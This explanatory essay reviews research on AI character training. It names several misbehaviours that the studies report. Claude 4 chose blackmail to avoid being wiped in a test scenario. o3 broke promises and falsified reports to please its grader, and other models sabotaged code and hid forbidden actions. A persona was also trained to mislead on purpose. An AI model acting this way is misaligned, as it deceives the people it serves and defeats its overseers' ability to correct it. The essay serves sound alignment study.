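AI companies don't disclose the full details of their character training. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built the first version with public code, data and models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and sycophantic ones. Three personas concern values more directly. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares deeply for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that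 looks helpful.

For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They revised the wording after seeing how early models turned out.

The first stage trains the model with DPO on preference pairs, with β at 0.1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a question in character, which gives the preferred reply. The model in training answers the same question without seeing the constitution, which gives the rejected reply. The method assumes that the teacher's reply is better, so no judge compares the two. Some questions came from an existing general collection, and the researchers had others written to bring out particular traits, which greatly reduced the amount of data they needed.

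In the second stage, the model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including one that asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both speakers with the same persona. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model had a detailed discussion about watching paint dry. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The prose in the conversations was much more varied than in the biographies, and including the conversations made the final model's writing less repetitive.

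Anthropic's method for Claude 3 uses a separate reward model, while the open version uses DPO on fixed pairs of replies. Maiya and colleagues suggest replacing the DPO stage with reinforcement learning. GLM wrote the preferred replies in these pairs and a different model wrote the rejected ones, so the replies differ in more than persona, and the student may learn GLM's general habits as well as the persona. Having GLM also write the rejected replies, without the constitution, would remove the differences that come from using two models.

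### Do the personas last?

Character training of this kind mostly changes the manner of a reply. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the ordinary Llama and its sarcastic and poetic versions all decline to name a seller. The ordinary model replies that it can't help, the sarcastic one suggests that the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone.

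Maiya and colleagues measured the change from the models' behavior rather than from their descriptions of themselves. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. An AI judge then guessed which trait the model had chosen from its reply to an ordinary question. From 25,000 replies, the researchers calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits, much as chess players are rated. The "flourishing" and "loving" constitutions both made models avoid arrogance, but the flourishing version was less sycophantic and the loving version was gentler. Training also weakened traits that the constitutions didn't mention but that conflicted with them.

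The three models became much more alike after training on the loving constitution. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The shared constitution probably explains much of this, but all three also learned from GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge. The researchers acknowledge that using models to judge models may make their results circular, and recommend repeating the tests with other judges and with people.

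They then tried to make the models drop their personas. In one test, they added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play and respond in a natural, genuine way", and used a small classifier, trained on replies without these instructions, to identify the persona. Models that had only a description in their prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The fully trained models kept their personas best on average. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a trait while it writes, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

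In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second. The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the persona in that second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often an AI judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from another method.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
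|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The second stage clearly helped, but self-reflection may not have been the reason. The stage gave the models 12,000 more examples of the persona, and the same number of ordinary in-character conversations might have worked as well. The classifier also responds to how a reply sounds. A loving model that keeps its gentle tone under pressure has the stable manner that most of the personas call for, but this doesn't show that it would protect someone's interests when a gentle tone wasn't enough.

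### Effects on ability

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests on the three value-related personas and concluded that only the misaligned one caused notable losses. Their own figures for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, don't quite support that:

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
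| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

On the test of truthfulness, Qwen lost about seven points with either of the two benevolent personas, far more than the margin of error. That is awkward for the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths. But Gemma scored slightly higher with the loving persona than the original model did, so these results don't show that warmth consistently lowers truthfulness scores. On the other four tests, the benevolent personas caused small losses at most, and Qwen gained more than ten points on one of them.

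The misaligned persona's lower scores were partly intentional, since its constitution tells the model to give plausible but misleading information. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, but the model may still have had the knowledge and answered incorrectly because it was trained to mislead.

### How Anthropic trains on its constitution

Anthropic now trains Claude using a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses of it in training. First, the model trains on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, predicting the next token as in pre-training. It then learns to imitate replies that another Claude model has revised to fit the constitution. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning in varied situations.

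Anthropic changed its methods after Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario. In the scenario, the model works as an email agent with an assigned goal, such as serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In one sample of reasoning that leads to blackmail, a model describes blackmail as an "ethical gray area" and then puts its goal first.

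Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. When a test differed from those chats, the model seems to have treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in line with its pre-training data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

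In the test, the model must rank conflicting values. After the new training, a model in Kyle's scenario considered five options and accepted the wipe, because the company's leaders had approved it and the model's own goal didn't justify coercion. It put legitimate oversight above its task and its survival. The researchers encouraged a similar ranking in some of their training data. Their most effective instruction for generating examples was for Claude to argue openly against a rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to people.

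### Which training carried over

The researchers first tried to reduce the misbehavior by training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. The table shows how often different versions misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
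| Similar dilemmas, where the AI does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action barely helped, but examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. To produce these examples, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction about ethics while it wrote the replies, then removed it before training so that the model would learn to reason that way without the instruction.

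The advice data was the most efficient. In these chats, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Claude has no dilemma of its own and no tools, so the data looks very unlike the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automatic audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had fixed the model's behaviour on the tests without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

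But giving advice wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than whose dilemma it was.

A large set of documents and stories also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in models built from a base model, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or dealing calmly with criticism in an ordinary difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on good mental health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

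The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose training situations that reward harmless behaviour, which should help preserve good values. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if cheating earned a reward.

The researchers asked models what Claude thinks about a question and, separately, what "you" think. The answers about Claude fitted the constitution better, and a gap remained even in Opus 4.5. This suggests that the models had learned a good deal about the character the constitution describes without fully adopting it as their own.

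### "Often generalizes poorly"

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

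The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over, and also reports attempts that didn't. But its evidence comes mainly from fictional dilemmas and automatic audits of older, smaller models, while Lindsey is writing after newer models caused trouble outside a test. Anthropic had also published case studies in July 2026 of several developers' models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Lindsey's assessment therefore seems the better guide to what a developer should expect by default, while Kutasov and colleagues' experiments seem more useful for working out what might improve it.

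### The goblins

A trait can also spread further than its developer wants. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. OpenAI trained its models to follow these instructions by rewarding suitably nerdy replies. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem.

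Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

The remaining third of the mentions came from replies without the Nerdy personality, and those replies had never received that reward. OpenAI later found that mentions had risen during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A tenfold increase in both cases would be easier to notice where the habit was already more common.

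OpenAI also describes how such a habit can build up. The reward makes the model mention creatures more often, some of that output becomes SFT data, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to mention them. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

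The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI doesn't report a matching run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the best test of its explanation, but the timing and the reward scores are strong evidence for it.

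Good character often doesn't spread as easily as mentions of goblins. One likely reason is that a model can mention a goblin in almost any reply without changing what the reply does, whereas honesty requires a different action in each situation, and the model has to recognise when it is called for. A developer who offers several personalities should probably expect their verbal habits to spread from one to another more readily than their values.

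### Pleasing the grader

A more basic objection to training character through rewards is that a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that, instead of learning to be honest. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model behave identically and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Their behavior differs once the grader is absent or rewards something else.

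Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developer. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. If the model changes its behaviour to suit the grader, it is following the grader.

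When the prompt stated the grader's wishes, models sometimes recognised it as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good, so the documents conveyed those wishes instead. The documents also had to give the grader and the leadership opposite wishes, because in early trials that described only one party, models tended to assume that the others agreed.

The researchers applied the method to saved versions of o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

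| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the difference between the two rates in log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), the scale the researchers use for their coding tests. A gap of zero would mean that beliefs about the grader had no effect.

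The late version looked very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and broke nearly nine promises in ten when it believed the opposite. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern, as did trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and even EU law, while its choices between those other parties changed much less.

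Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Another group had taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to pass coding tests by editing the test files. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The shift for Kimi K2.5 rose less, from 2 points to 15.

### How far the objection reaches

The o3 run is a poor stand-in for character training because it included no safety training and rewarded the model for results. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one such run, mostly with short programming tasks. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a model that showed no effect might not have absorbed them. In tests on models they had trained to please a particular party, the method usually identified the right party, but it worked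 less well on the model trained to please users.

Much character training also uses no grader. Kutasov and colleagues got large improvements by training a model to predict the text of documents, stories and example replies. Maiya and colleagues used only DPO pairs and SFT. The objection applies more directly to methods like the one Anthropic used for Claude 3, in which a preference model scores the replies.

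That distinction is only partly reassuring, because companies usually follow imitation with a lot of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Using a monitor that reads the model's activations, Anthropic also found signs that the model was thinking about graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. These signs don't show that the model was obeying a grader, though it would have to think about one to do so.

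Grader-pleasing could also help explain why alignment training generalises poorly. A model might learn that graders of blackmail tests dislike blackmail without learning anything about sabotage. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an earlier study that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Kutasov and colleagues' best results are some evidence against this explanation for Claude, since training on advice to users changed what the model did in a very different situation. But a model that predicts what a test measures and acts to please could also have produced those results. Anthropic could check more directly with Højmark and colleagues' method, by training two copies of Claude on documents that disagree about whether its grader rewards honesty and seeing whether both copies still keep their promises.
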